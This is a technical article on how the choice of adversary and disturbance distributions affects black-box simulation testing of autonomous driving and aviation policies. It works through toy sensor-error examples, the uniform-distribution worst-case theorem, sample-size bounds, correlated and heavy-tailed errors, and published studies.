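# Choosing the adversary distribution when testing autonomous policies for safety

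## What an adversary distribution does in a safety test

An autonomous policy is a program that controls a machine, such as a car, truck or aircraft, by turning sensor readings into actions. Engineers do much of their testing of these policies in simulation, because causing real crashes is dangerous and expensive and because a mature policy fails too rarely for ordinary operation to reveal its faults. A simulation with perfect sensors and well-behaved traffic would reveal little, so engineers add a second program, the adversary, which disturbs the run. It may shift a sensor reading, make another driver brake hard or send a gust of wind across a runway.

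The adversary picks its disturbances from a probability distribution, called the adversary distribution, which the tester must choose. Some testers draw every disturbance evenly from a fixed range. Others specify a bell curve, fit a model to recorded sensor errors, or train a program to find the policy's weaknesses. The choice affects which failures a test finds and how probable they look, and it determines how much evidence of safety a test without failures provides.

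### The parts of a simulation test

Most of the vocabulary here comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021), which puts methods from optimisation, robot path planning, reinforcement learning and rare-event statistics into one notation. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers the same problems at book length and adds formal methods. MIT Press plans to publish it in November 2026, and three of its four authors also worked on the survey.

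The system under test is the policy whose safety is in question, and the environment is everything the simulator models around it. At each time step, the adversary applies a disturbance. The sequence of disturbances over a run of T steps is the disturbance trajectory, x = (x₁, …, x_T). Corso and colleagues hold the policy and the environment fixed, so x alone determines what happens. They write the resulting sequence of environment states as f(x), where f stands for running the simulator.

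The safety property, ψ, is a condition on that sequence of states. In one of the survey's examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. A run that breaks the condition is a failure, written f(x) ∉ ψ. A single run can refute a safety property but not a "liveness" property, which requires that some good event eventually happens, because that event might have come after the simulation stopped.

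Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) test the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. On a simulated highway, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane, and at every step the adversary adds an error to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. A collision counts as a failure. The test treats the software as a black box that receives observations and returns control actions.

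A system that testers treat this way is a black box. The survey uses the term for any system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about, so a large neural network can count as a black box even for engineers who can read all its weights. The alternative is formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists. But it has trouble scaling to large systems, and for many of them black-box testing is the only feasible option. Black-box testing can find failures but cannot prove that none exist, so when it finds none, any resulting confidence in the system depends on how the tester drew x.

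### Three tasks

Testers run these simulations for different purposes, and Corso and colleagues distinguish three.

Falsification is the search for any failing run at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

A single run found by falsification can reveal a bug or failure mode that nobody had thought of. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, writing about industrial control design, distinguish between representing an uncertain input as a free choice within constraints and representing it as a random draw from a distribution. Falsification is defined without probability, so it needs only the free choice. It still needs the constraints, because an adversary without limits could crash any car by blinding its sensors.

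Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing run that is easiest to believe in:

maximise p(x) over all x with f(x) ∉ ψ.

The disturbance model p is a probability distribution over disturbance trajectories, with higher density on those the tester considers more likely in operation. A crash that requires only slightly poor sensor readings therefore scores higher than one that requires ten rare sensor errors in a row.

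Failure probability estimation drops the individual run and asks how often the system fails overall:

P(fail) = E_p[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ].

The indicator 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} equals one when a run fails and zero otherwise. Its expectation over disturbance trajectories drawn from p is the share of runs that would fail if the disturbance model were right. According to the survey, this number is important for acceptance and certification, where a regulator may have to accept that a complex system will sometimes fail and decide how often is tolerable.

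The most-likely failure and the failure probability both depend by definition on the disturbance model p. Without p they are undefined, and running more simulations doesn't help. A tester who has only a simulator and a range of permitted disturbances can falsify but can't do the other tasks on this list.

### The disturbance model and the adversary distribution

To run a test, the tester needs a second distribution, the adversary distribution q, from which the adversary draws disturbance trajectories. Each trajectory has a density under the disturbance model p, but according to the survey, trajectories "can be chosen freely by the adversary". Testers write p from expert knowledge or learn it from data, and it can be wrong because it is an assumption about the world. They choose q for the test, so it can be wasteful or badly aimed, but it can't be wrong about operation because it isn't meant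 to describe it.

People confuse p and q partly because they are equal in the simplest procedure, plain Monte Carlo testing. The tester draws disturbances from p, and the fraction of runs that fail directly estimates the failure probability. But this can take a very large number of runs. Warner and colleagues ran their truck 2,000 times with position errors drawn from a Gaussian disturbance model they had written themselves, and saw no collisions. They then trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, and it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs of the same cut-in manoeuvre.

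Both tests used the same planner and the same p, and only q differed. The 94.6% measures how well the adversary had learned to cause crashes, not the truck's crash rate. The zero out of 2,000 is evidence about that rate, provided the Gaussian model describes the sensor reasonably well. To estimate a failure probability from runs drawn from another q, a tester has to weight each failing run by p(x)/q(x), its importance weight.

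How much p and q matter therefore depends on the task. In falsification, q determines whether and how soon a failure turns up, but a failing run counts as a failure regardless of how the adversary found it. An estimate of how likely the failure is helps in deciding whether to spend money on fixing it. In most-likely failure analysis, p determines the right answer, and q affects only whether the search finds it. The true failure probability also depends on p and not on q, but a poor q makes the estimate noisy, and a q that never generates some of the failing trajectories leaves their contribution out of the estimate.

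The same division applies to the final verdict. Corso and colleagues allow a tester to call a system safe if no failure has appeared after adequate exploration of the possible disturbances, or if the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. The first judgment depends on which disturbances were sampled from q, while the second can be no more reliable than p, even if the sampling is flawless. Writing for the Stanford AI Lab, the survey's team named as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

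### A sensor that errs at ten steps

A small invented example illustrates these dependencies with numbers. A car measures the distance to an obstacle at ten successive steps. At step t the sensor errs by xₜ metres, and the car crashes if the ten errors sum to more than 15. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk based on the textbook, uses a similar example from aviation, in which two aircraft are on a collision course and a series of observation errors can mislead a controller. The figures below are exact for the toy problem, apart from rounding, but do not describe a real sensor.

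Suppose that three testers write three different disturbance models for this sensor.

| Disturbance model | Standard deviation of one error | Standard deviation of the sum | Crash probability | Expected crashes in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−3, 3], independent at each step | 1.73 | 5.48 | 0.0025 (1 in 405) | 4.9 |
| Standard normal, independent at each step | 1 | 3.16 | 0.00000105 (1 in 950,000) | 0.002 |
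| One standard normal error, held for all ten steps | 1 | 10 | 0.067 (1 in 15) | 134 |

In the uniform model, if each error is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the car crashes when the ten rescaled errors sum to more than 7.5. By symmetry, this is as likely as a sum below 2.5, and the standard formula for sums of uniform variables gives a probability of (2.5¹⁰ − 10 × 1.5¹⁰ + 45 × 0.5¹⁰)/10!, or about 0.0025. If the errors are independent and normal, their variances add up to 10, so the sum has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16 and the crash threshold is 4.74 standard deviations above the mean. If a single error persists for the whole run, the sum is ten times that error, so the car crashes whenever the error exceeds 1.5.

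The two normal models give the same distribution of sensor error at any single step, so a histogram of thousands of errors would show the same bell curve for both. They differ only in how errors are correlated over time, but their crash probabilities differ by a factor of about 64,000, because independent errors mostly cancel over ten steps and a persistent error does not.

Even a much weaker correlation makes crashes far more likely. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, and the errors are jointly normal, the variance of the sum rises from 10 to 19 and the crash probability rises from 1 in 950,000 to about 1 in 3,500. A campaign of 10,000 runs would then produce about three crashes, whereas with independent errors it would almost certainly produce none. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023)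 notes that, in testing generally, leaving a small correlation between steps out of the model can make a real failure mode undiscoverable.

The most likely failure is less sensitive to the choice of distribution. Under independent normal errors, the density of a trajectory falls as the sum of its squared errors grows, so the most likely way for the total error to exceed 15 is an error of slightly more than 1.5 at every step. A trajectory with errors of just over 2.5 at six steps and none at the other four also crashes the car, but its density is about 1,800 times lower. The persistent-error model has the same most likely failure, even though its crash probability is vastly different. The uniform model gives every trajectory inside its range the same density, 1/6¹⁰, so no failure in that range is more likely than another.

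The density of the most likely failure does not measure risk. Under independent normal errors, the density is roughly 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, but the probability of a crash is about one in a million because it includes every failing trajectory. Density also depends on the units, so recording the same errors in centimetres would shrink the figure by a factor of 10²⁰ without changing how often the car crashes. Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily misread such values as a sign of exceptionally low risk, especially without context.

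Falsification depends only on the permitted range of errors, not on any of the three probabilities. If errors can be as large as 3 in either direction, a tester can construct a failure by hand, using an error of 1.6 at every step. If the permitted range were [−1.5, 1.5], the errors could never sum to more than 15, so there would be no failure to find.

If a tester uses the uniform distribution as q because it is convenient, and counts crashes without weighting them, about five crashes will appear in 2,000 runs, an apparent rate of 1 in 400. That rate is more than 2,000 times too high if the sensor's real errors are independent and standard normal, and 27 times too low if the real error is a standard normal one that persists through the run. The simulated runs would look the same in either case, so the tester needs another source of information to determine which applies.

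## What uniform random testing can and cannot find

A tester with no data on a sensor's errors can often still state their range. If the datasheet puts the largest distance error at 3 metres, a uniform random adversary can draw each error independently from between −3 and 3, with every value equally likely. Another laboratory can repeat the test if it knows the range and the random seed. Because equal parts of the range get equal probability, the test also favours no failure in advance. The uniform distribution has the greatest entropy of any distribution on an interval, which is the usual formal argument for choosing it when nothing else is known. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, give "When in doubt, use the uniform distribution" as a folk theorem, the engineer's version of this argument.

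This neutrality applies only to the variable the tester draws. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes to a halt at a constant rate between 1 and 10 m/s², so it needs between 45 and 450 metres to stop. If the adversary draws the braking rate uniformly, 56% of the stops are harder than 5 m/s². If it draws the stopping distance uniformly, only 11% are, although the range of possible stops is the same.

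### How many runs a clean test needs

Let ε be the probability that a single run fails when its disturbances come from q. If the runs are independent of one another, all N of them pass with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. A tester who wants to see at least one failure with confidence 1 − δ needs this probability to be no larger than δ:

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

The inequality flips because ln(1 − ε) is negative. For ε = δ = 0.01, the tester needs 459 runs. If all 459 pass, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that q produces failures less than 1% of the time. By the same formula, Warner and colleagues' 2,000 truck runs without a collision imply, with 99% confidence, that the collision probability under their Gaussian model is below 0.23%.

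Measuring the failure probability takes many more runs than seeing one failure. If k of N runs fail, the natural estimate is k/N, and the Chernoff bound limits the chance that this estimate is wrong by more than ε to 2e^(−2Nε²). Here ε is the permitted error, not the failure probability. Requiring the chance to be at most δ gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| ε | δ | Runs to see one failure of probability ε | Runs to estimate the failure probability to within ε |
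|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 22 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 59 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 459 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 6,905 | 3,800,452 |

The Chernoff bound limits absolute error, so it is poorly suited to rare failures. Knowing a failure probability to within 0.01 doesn't help if the true value is one in a million. Seeing at least one such failure with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million runs, but estimating its probability to within one in a million takes about 2.6 trillion by the Chernoff formula.

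Neither derivation depends on the shape of q or the number of disturbances in a run. The runs must be independent draws from the same distribution, but the steps within a run may be correlated in any way. Both bounds therefore hold for any fixed q, including a uniform or Gaussian one.

But these bounds are on the probability of failure under q, and that probability depends on the choice of q. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998) show this with two extreme cases. For the same system, the failure probability is zero if the distribution puts no probability on the failing region, and one if it puts all its probability there. They write that the number is meaningless without some reason for the choice of distribution.

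In the ten-step sensor example, where a uniform q crashes the car once in 405 runs, 459 runs have about a one-in-three chance of finding no crashes. The tester would then correctly conclude that the failure probability under q is below 1%, but the car would still crash 6.7% of the time if the real sensor had the persistent normal error.

The tester can turn a bound under q into a bound under p by multiplying it by the largest value of p(x)/q(x). For ten independent standard normal errors and a uniform q on [−3, 3], that value is above 6,000, so a bound of 1% under q becomes a bound of more than 60 under p, which is useless because probabilities never exceed 1. For a persistent error, which repeats at all ten steps, no finite multiplier exists, because a q that draws each step independently has zero probability of drawing ten identical errors.

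A test that finds no failures also doesn't establish how bad the worst trajectory is. Bai and colleagues bound the probability that a uniform draw lands near the disturbances that produce it. If each of n disturbances has a range of length one and "near" means within ε in each, the probability is at most (2ε)ⁿ. With ten disturbances and ε = 0.05, the bound is one in ten billion.

Their numerical example shows the difference. They took a control system with four uncertain parameters, each between −½ and ½, and drew 4,603 combinations uniformly. Every one was stable, so with 99% confidence the unstable combinations fill no more than 0.1% of the box. Yet they also point out that the system is unstable whenever the first parameter equals 0.01, because one of its coefficients is then zero. These unstable combinations form a slice that passes close to the centre of the box, but it is so thin that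 uniform sampling has practically no chance of hitting it.

### When the uniform distribution is the worst case

Uniform sampling would have a much stronger defence if it were pessimistic, so that a system that did well under it would do at least as well in operation. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, proved that this is so under certain conditions. They worked on control systems with uncertain parameters, such as a capacitor whose value varies in manufacture. Call the set of all parameter combinations for which the system performs acceptably the safe set. In the general form that Lagoa and Barmish give in their tutorial, the conditions are:

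- Each parameter's deviation from its nominal value lies in a known interval [−r, r].
- The deviations are independent of one another.
- Each deviation has a density that is symmetric about zero and does not increase away from zero.
- The safe set is convex, so that the straight line between two safe combinations is safe throughout, and symmetric, so that reversing all the signs of a safe combination leaves it safe.

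Among all distributions that meet these conditions, the uniform distribution over the full intervals gives the lowest probability of landing in the safe set. The 1997 paper proves this for polynomial stability, where the convex, symmetric set is a target region in the complex plane.

The reasoning has two steps. First, any density that is symmetric and does not increase away from zero is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals [−t, t] with t no larger than r. A mixture can't give a lower probability of safety than its worst component, so only uniform densities need checking. Second, if one deviation is fixed at x, the remaining slice of a convex, symmetric safe set is largest at x = 0 and never grows as x moves away from zero. Widening the interval for x therefore can't raise the average size of the slice, so the widest interval is the worst case.

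The theorem's condition that the density must "not increase" is sometimes misstated. Bai and colleagues restate it with "nondecreasing" densities, which would make the theorem false, since a density concentrated at the ends of the interval can do worse than the uniform one.

Bai and colleagues also objected that the safe sets of real control problems are generally neither convex nor symmetric. They did not extend the theorem to such sets, but they proved two other properties of the uniform distribution. One concerns a tester who knows the volume of the failing region but not its location. Any non-uniform distribution gives some regions of that volume a probability higher than their volume and others a lower one, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Only the uniform distribution avoids both errors wherever the region lies. They call this result intuitively clear and note that the best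 distribution, in this sense, is whichever one is used to define volume. A tester who measured volume in stopping distances instead of braking rates would therefore get a different best distribution.

Their other result concerns a search for the worst value of a performance measure that changes at a limited rate. Uniform sampling needs no more runs than any other fixed distribution in the class they consider to get within a fixed distance of the worst value for every such measure. If a distribution samples some region less often, there is always a measure whose worst value lies there. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so even the best fixed distribution may need too many to be practical. The comparison also excludes adversaries that learn from one run to the next. *Worst-case distribution analysis of stochastic programs* (2004) does extend the 1997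 theorem, replacing the safe set with a symmetric performance score whose high-scoring regions are convex.

### Safe sets with awkward shapes

A driving policy can easily break the convexity condition. Suppose a single sensor error persists for the whole run, and the car crashes if the error is between 1.5 and 2 metres in either direction. Smaller errors are harmless, and a filter discards any reading that is off by more than 2 metres. Drawing the error uniformly from [−3, 3] crashes the car one time in six, while drawing it from [−2, 2] crashes the car one time in four. The wider range causes fewer crashes because a larger share of its errors are harmless.

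For such cases Lagoa and Barmish prescribe searching over the widths of the intervals. Under their Truncation Principle, the worst distribution in their class is always uniform on some interval [−t, t] for each parameter, where t may be smaller than r or, in the limit, zero. In a circuit with two uncertain capacitors, where the output had to stay within 96.3 volts, full-range uniform sampling gave a success probability of 0.691, while the worst pair of narrower intervals gave 0.486. They found that pair by trying a grid of widths, which is feasible for two parameters but not for many.

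When testing estimates an average instead of a probability, the recommended distribution may hold some parameters fixed. Lagoa and Barmish show that the average gain of a ladder of nine resistors is highest when three resistors stay at their nominal values and the other six vary uniformly. The average gain was then 0.186, compared with 0.155 when all nine varied.

A simpler remedy for a safe set that is convex but not symmetric is symmetrization, which counts a draw x as safe only if both x and −x are safe. The set of such draws is convex and symmetric, so the theorem applies to it, and its probability under uniform sampling is a lower bound on the probability of safety for every distribution in the class. In the sensor example, the safe set is asymmetric because the car crashes only if the ten errors sum to more than 15. Symmetrization also counts sums below −15 as failures, which doubles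 the failure probability under uniform sampling from 0.25% to 0.49%. The car must therefore crash less than 0.49% of the time if the errors are independent on [−3, 3] with any symmetric density that does not increase away from zero.

Even without convexity, the uniform distribution is the worst case if shrinking any of the disturbances towards zero never turns a safe run into a failure. This condition often doesn't hold when disturbances offset each other. For example, six errors of +3 and four of −3 sum to 6, and the car is safe. Shrinking the four negative errors to zero raises the sum to 18, which can cause a failure.

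### The same sensor with correlated errors

Now the car crashes whenever the sum of the ten errors is above 15 or below −15. The safe set is convex and symmetric, so if the worst-case claim fails, the distribution of the errors must be the reason. In every row of the table, each error is between −3 and 3, and the percentages come from direct calculation.

| How the ten errors arise | Condition broken | Runs that fail |
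|---|---|---|
| Independent, triangular density with its peak at zero | None | 0.006% |
| Independent, uniform | None | 0.49% |
| Independent, either −3 or +3 with equal probability | Density may not increase away from zero | 10.9% |
| Independent, uniform on [0, 3] | Symmetry about zero | 50% |
| Uniform, each error held for two steps | Independence | 5.1% |
| Uniform, each error held for five steps | Independence | 25% |
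| Uniform, one error held for all ten steps | Independence | 50% |

When all the theorem's conditions hold, the uniform result is an upper bound, and uniform errors are far more damaging than triangular ones. If any condition fails, that bound no longer holds. Disturbances at the limits of their range are realistic, since an actuator can stick at full travel. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a test of this kind on driving policies, with 500 runs for each policy. As the disturbances moved towards the limits, the baseline policy's performance dropped faster than that of policies trained against an adversary.

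As with the normal errors earlier, correlation raises the failure rate without changing the distribution of any single error. An error that lasts the whole run raises the rate to about a hundred times the supposed worst case, and one that lasts only two steps raises it tenfold.

The theorem itself is sound. It came out of manufacturing, where two components from different production lines can plausibly vary independently. But successive errors of one sensor usually share a cause, such as a miscalibration or a wet lens. If the tester treats a persistent error as one uncertain quantity instead of ten, the theorem applies again and correctly gives 50% as the worst case. The guarantee therefore depends on the tester correctly judging which quantities are independent.

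Lagoa and Barmish cover one form of dependence. They replace the box of permitted errors with a ball, and assume that all directions are equally likely and that larger deviations are no more likely than smaller ones. Uniform sampling from the ball is then the worst case if scaling a safe combination of errors down towards zero always leaves it safe, which is a weaker condition than convexity. For the sensor, uniform sampling from the smallest ball that contains the box gives a failure rate of 8.2%, even though that ball allows single errors of more than 9 metres. This rate is still far below 50% because a constant error points in one particular direction, and the ball gives that direction no extra weight.

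In practice, disturbances are often correlated over time. *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) gives power networks, navigation systems and air traffic management as examples, and says it is unclear whether protecting against independent noise is enough. In its experiments, controllers designed for correlated disturbances had lower costs under correlated noise than controllers designed for independent noise, and were only mildly overcautious when the noise was independent.

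### Why independent disturbances cancel

An independent adversary draws each error without reference to earlier ones, so a large positive error is as likely to be followed by a negative error as a positive one. Over a long run, the errors mostly offset each other. The sum of T independent uniform errors from [−r, r] has a standard deviation of r√(T/3). If a single error is drawn from the same distribution and held for T steps, the sum has a standard deviation of rT/√3, which is √T times as large.

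A finer time step has the same effect. Suppose the tester simulates the manoeuvre in 100 steps instead of 10 but keeps the car, the range of sensor errors and the 1.5-metre limit on the average error the same. Independent uniform errors now cause a crash in fewer than one run in 10¹⁷, while a constant error still causes one in half of all runs. A tester who refines the simulator to make it more realistic can therefore remove almost every failure from the results without noticing.

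Sustained behaviour is hard to reach for the same reason. The chance that a uniform error from [−3, 3] exceeds 1.5 is one in four, so ten such errors in a row turn up about once in a million runs. If the adversary draws another driver's acceleration afresh at every step, the draws mostly cancel out, and the driver hardly ever brakes firmly for several seconds. Berger and Abraham (2024), in *RAnGE*, saw this cancelling in a robot that searches an area while an outside force pushes it. Its controller did about as well under random pushes as under none, whereas a worst-case push, which could respond to the robot's state and the controller's current action, made it do worse.

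Independent draws suit failures that need only a brief trigger. If the policy fails whenever a single disturbance falls in one particular hundredth of its range, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of triggering the failure, and a longer run raises that chance. Uniform testing is reasonable for finding crashes caused by one bad reading and failures that fill a large part of the disturbance space. It is poor at finding failures caused by slow drift and failures that need many disturbances to line up.

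A tester can keep the uniform distribution and avoid most of the cancelling by drawing fewer random values, such as one braking rate for the whole run. The results then depend heavily on the range and shape of that one distribution.

### One cruise controller under two distributions

In *A probabilistic approach for validation of advanced driver assistance systems*, Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2004) tested an adaptive cruise controller in this way. The controller is designed to keep a car 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead and can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s². Both vehicles start at 30 m/s, and the only disturbance is the acceleration of the leading vehicle. The case is simple enough to solve exactly. If the leader brakes harder than 3.015 m/s², the following car hits it unless the driver steps in. With gentler braking, the following car stops in time.

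With the leader's acceleration uniform between −10 and 0 m/s², the exact probability of a run without a collision is 30.15%, and 50,000 simulated runs gave 30.7%. The same controller avoided a collision in 97.8% of runs when the acceleration instead followed a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1.5 m/s², cut off at −10 and 10 m/s², which roughly matched measurements from field tests. The authors consider about 95% the right level for highway cruising, so the controller fails badly under the uniform distribution but passes under the Gaussian.

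Part of the difference comes from the ranges, because the uniform leader always brakes and the Gaussian one accelerates half the time. If the Gaussian leader always braked too, the controller would fail in 4.4% of runs instead of 2.2%, still far from 70%. Most of the gap comes from the shape of the distribution, because the uniform one makes braking at 9 m/s² as likely as braking gently.

Here uniform testing exaggerates the danger, as expected from the theorem for a single symmetric disturbance. Independent draws at every step would have widened the gap between the two results. The uniform leader would have braked at about 5 m/s² on average and caused a collision in nearly every run, while the Gaussian leader would have kept a nearly constant speed and almost never caused one.

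When Gietelink and colleagues also drew both vehicles' speeds and their initial distance from Gaussians, the share of runs without a collision fell to 86.8%, below the 95% level, which changed the conclusion again. The repeated simulations also showed that the Chernoff bound is conservative. Under the Gaussian acceleration distribution, sets of 100 runs estimated the probability to within 0.03 in 98% of cases, whereas the bound requires 2,559 runs. But more runs could not have shown which of the three results described real traffic.

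A much larger comparison, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It ran four fixed reinforcement-learning policies on a simulated navigation task, with 10,000 episodes per setting, and counted an episode as a failure if the policy missed its goal or exceeded a safety budget. Noise on the actions alone made almost no difference, whether it was Gaussian or uniform. One policy failed in 10.4% of episodes under Gaussian noise and 10.8% under uniform noise of the same nominal strength. With noise of that strength on both its actions and its observations, it failed in 47.9% of episodes under Gaussian noise and 32.2% under uniform noise. The other three policies also did worse under Gaussian noise in this setting.

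The uniform distribution was therefore not the worst case here, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares distributions on the same interval. A Gaussian is unbounded, and if its standard deviation equals the half-width of the uniform range, it has three times the variance. GS and colleagues' statistical bounds on their failure rates are exact for each noise setting. For the policy above, they put the failure probability below 49.1% under one noise setting and below 33.3% under the other.

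## Disturbance models written by the tester

More episodes would not have shown which of those noise settings was realistic. A tester with no recordings of real disturbances has to write the disturbance model p from judgement, a datasheet or a requirement. The tester must decide which quantities to disturb, over what range and scale, how heavy the tails should be, how errors at different steps are related, and whether they depend on the situation. Each decision makes some failures possible in the test and rules out others, and a failure that requires a disturbance outside the range of p has probability zero however long the test runs.

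### Which quantities to disturb

In the truck trial, Warner and colleagues disturbed only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, leaving errors in heading and velocity to future work. Their adversary changes the output of the perception software, so it can't show how that software itself fails. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) puts the adversary one stage earlier, where it alters the points returned by a laser scanner according to a model of bad weather. In one resulting failure, the tracking software misread a vehicle accelerating straight ahead as turning right. The prediction software then predicted that the vehicle would cross in front of the car under test, which could make the car brake unnecessarily.

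An adversary can also disturb what other people do. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a car turning left across the path of an oncoming one. Every 0.18 seconds, the oncoming driver could drive normally, speed up or slow down by 1.5 or 3 m/s², toggle the turn signal, or switch between intending to turn and intending to go straight. From one starting position, the search found a collision in which the oncoming car toggled its signal and then drove straight on. The car under test predicted that it would turn and pulled out in front of it. The test could not have exposed this reliance on turn signals if the adversary had controlled only the oncoming car's acceleration.

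When a policy steers from camera images, the disturbance is a whole image, and one that looks realistic may not affect the policy realistically. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied small neural networks that steer a simulated car, and they needed a mathematical description of fog. They first tried Koschmieder's model, an equation with one physical parameter that fades the scene and adds scattered light. On the road area of the image, it matched the simulator's fog fairly well, with an R² of 0.848. But the network reacted far more strongly to the equation's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the model. Analytic models of night failed the same test.

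A tester who had checked only the resemblance would have blamed the network for failures that the simulator's fog doesn't cause. The study gives no figure for the difference in reaction, and its reference was rendered fog, which may differ from real fog. Still, comparing how the policy responds to the model with how it responds to the condition itself is a good check for any disturbance model.

### Range and scale

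A test with a narrow range of disturbances can miss failures. In the left-turn test, the adversary could make the oncoming driver brake at most 3 m/s² harder than normal, so it could not find a collision that required an extra 8 m/s². A wide range lets the adversary cause unavoidable failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a simulation can almost always reach some failure, since an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it. Their method trains an adversary to look for likely failures, so the tester can keep a wide range but give its extremes a low density.

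Cutting off the tails of a distribution can greatly change the failure probability without changing the most likely failure. In the ten-step sensor example with independent standard normal errors, the car crashes once in 950,000 runs, most likely through an error of about 1.5 at every step. If the tester cuts the distribution off at ±1.6, that steady error is still the most likely failure. But the cutoff rules out nearly all other crashes, so the crash probability falls to about one in 10¹⁵.

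The dangerous values may also lie in the middle of the range. After dropping the fog equation, Ghalan and colleagues rendered each view in clear and in degraded conditions and blended the two images in every proportion. They calculated the average steering deviation along the road as a multiple of the deviation the lane margin allows. For a network trained only on clear images, this was 0.69 in full-strength fog on an arterial road but 1.01 with a 41% blend. With low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 with a 60% blend. A disturbance model containing only "clear" and "fog" assigns no probability to the worst strength.

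These figures need some caution because nobody drove the car at the intermediate strengths, and a blend of two images is not the same as thinner fog. In the laps driven at full strength, the network left its lane every time, even though the calculation for that strength put it within tolerance.

Scale matters most when the adversary disturbs several quantities at once. Suppose the errors xᵢ are independent and normal with standard deviations σᵢ, and the system fails when a weighted sum Σaᵢxᵢ reaches a threshold c. The most likely failure minimises Σxᵢ²/σᵢ² at that threshold, which gives

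xᵢ = c aᵢσᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²σⱼ².

The contribution of each error to the failure, aᵢxᵢ, is therefore proportional to aᵢ²σᵢ². If the tester makes one sensor five times noisier, its contribution grows 25-fold relative to the others, and the most likely failure may become one caused mainly by sensor error instead of traffic. Multiplying every σ by the same factor changes the failure probability but not the most likely failure. In the sensor example, doubling the standard deviation raises the crash probability to one in 113.

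Corso and Kochenderfer changed the standard deviations of the disturbances in a second scenario, in which a car approaches a crosswalk as a pedestrian steps out. The adversary controls the pedestrian's acceleration and adds errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. With standard deviations of 1 m/s² for acceleration, 0.2 m for position and 0.5 m/s for velocity, the search produced a description of a collision that involved only the pedestrian's acceleration. When they raised the standard deviations of the measurement errors to 1 m and 1 m/s, the description also included a steady velocity error of 0.26 m/s, which made the car misjudge where the pedestrian was.

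The car and the simulator were the same in both tests, so any trajectory that caused a collision under one set of scales also caused one under the other. The search looked for a short rule, such as "the acceleration always equals this value", rather than a single trajectory, and scored the rule by the average density of the failing trajectories that obey it. If the first collision still happens with no sensor error, that version has a higher density under the second model than the failure the search returned for that model.

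The reported densities, 9.4 × 10⁻³ and 1.3 × 10⁻²³, also don't show that the second failure is rarer in the real world, because the wider bell curves alone lower the density of an error-free measurement by a factor of 100 at every step.

### Tails and the most likely failure

Under the standard normal model, an error of size x adds x²/2 to the negative logarithm of a trajectory's density. Switching to a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, changes which crash is most likely, because the same error then adds only 2 ln(1 + x²/3).

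The ten errors can reach the crash threshold of 15 metres through a steady error of 1.5 metres at every step, or through a single error of 15 metres and nine zeros. Under the standard normal model, leaving out constants, the steady error scores 11.25 and the single error 112.5, where a lower score means more likely. Under the Student-t model, the steady error scores 11.2 and the single error 8.7, so the single error's density is about 13 times higher.

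The Student-t errors also have a larger standard deviation, 1.73 instead of 1, but that isn't the reason. In the next table, all three models have this standard deviation. The scores leave out constants, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Independent errors with standard deviation 1.73 | Crash probability | Score of a steady 1.5 | Score of one error of 15 | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
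| Uniform on [−3, 3] | 0.25% | Same as every other failure | Outside the range | All failures tie |
| Normal | 0.31% | 3.75 | 37.5 | 1.5 at every step |
| Student-t, three degrees of freedom | 0.65% | 11.2 | 8.7 | One error of 12.9 and nine of 0.23 |

The crash probabilities differ by less than a factor of three, but the most likely failures are very different. An engineer who sees the result from the normal distribution would look for a miscalibrated sensor, while one who sees the Student-t result would look for a single extreme reading, which a filter could discard. Both faults may be real, but a report containing only the most likely failure would omit one of them.

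*Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2023) calls these two routes the "conspiracy" principle, for light tails, and the "catastrophe" principle, for heavy tails. In the heavy-tailed case, a sum of independent variables becomes extremely large because of its biggest term, not because many small deviations point the same way (Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni, *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, 2018). *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (2022) proves that, in the setting it studies, when one large term isn't enough, the most likely route uses the smallest number of large terms needed.

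These results apply to extremes, and a test may not be extreme enough. If the car crashed at a total error of 10 metres instead of 15, the steady error would be the most likely failure under the Student-t model too. Even at 15 metres, the steady error remains a local optimum, so a search that improves a trajectory by small changes could settle there and miss the single jump. If the tester cuts the Student-t distribution off at ±3, a crash needs errors at six or more steps, so a single jump can't cause one.

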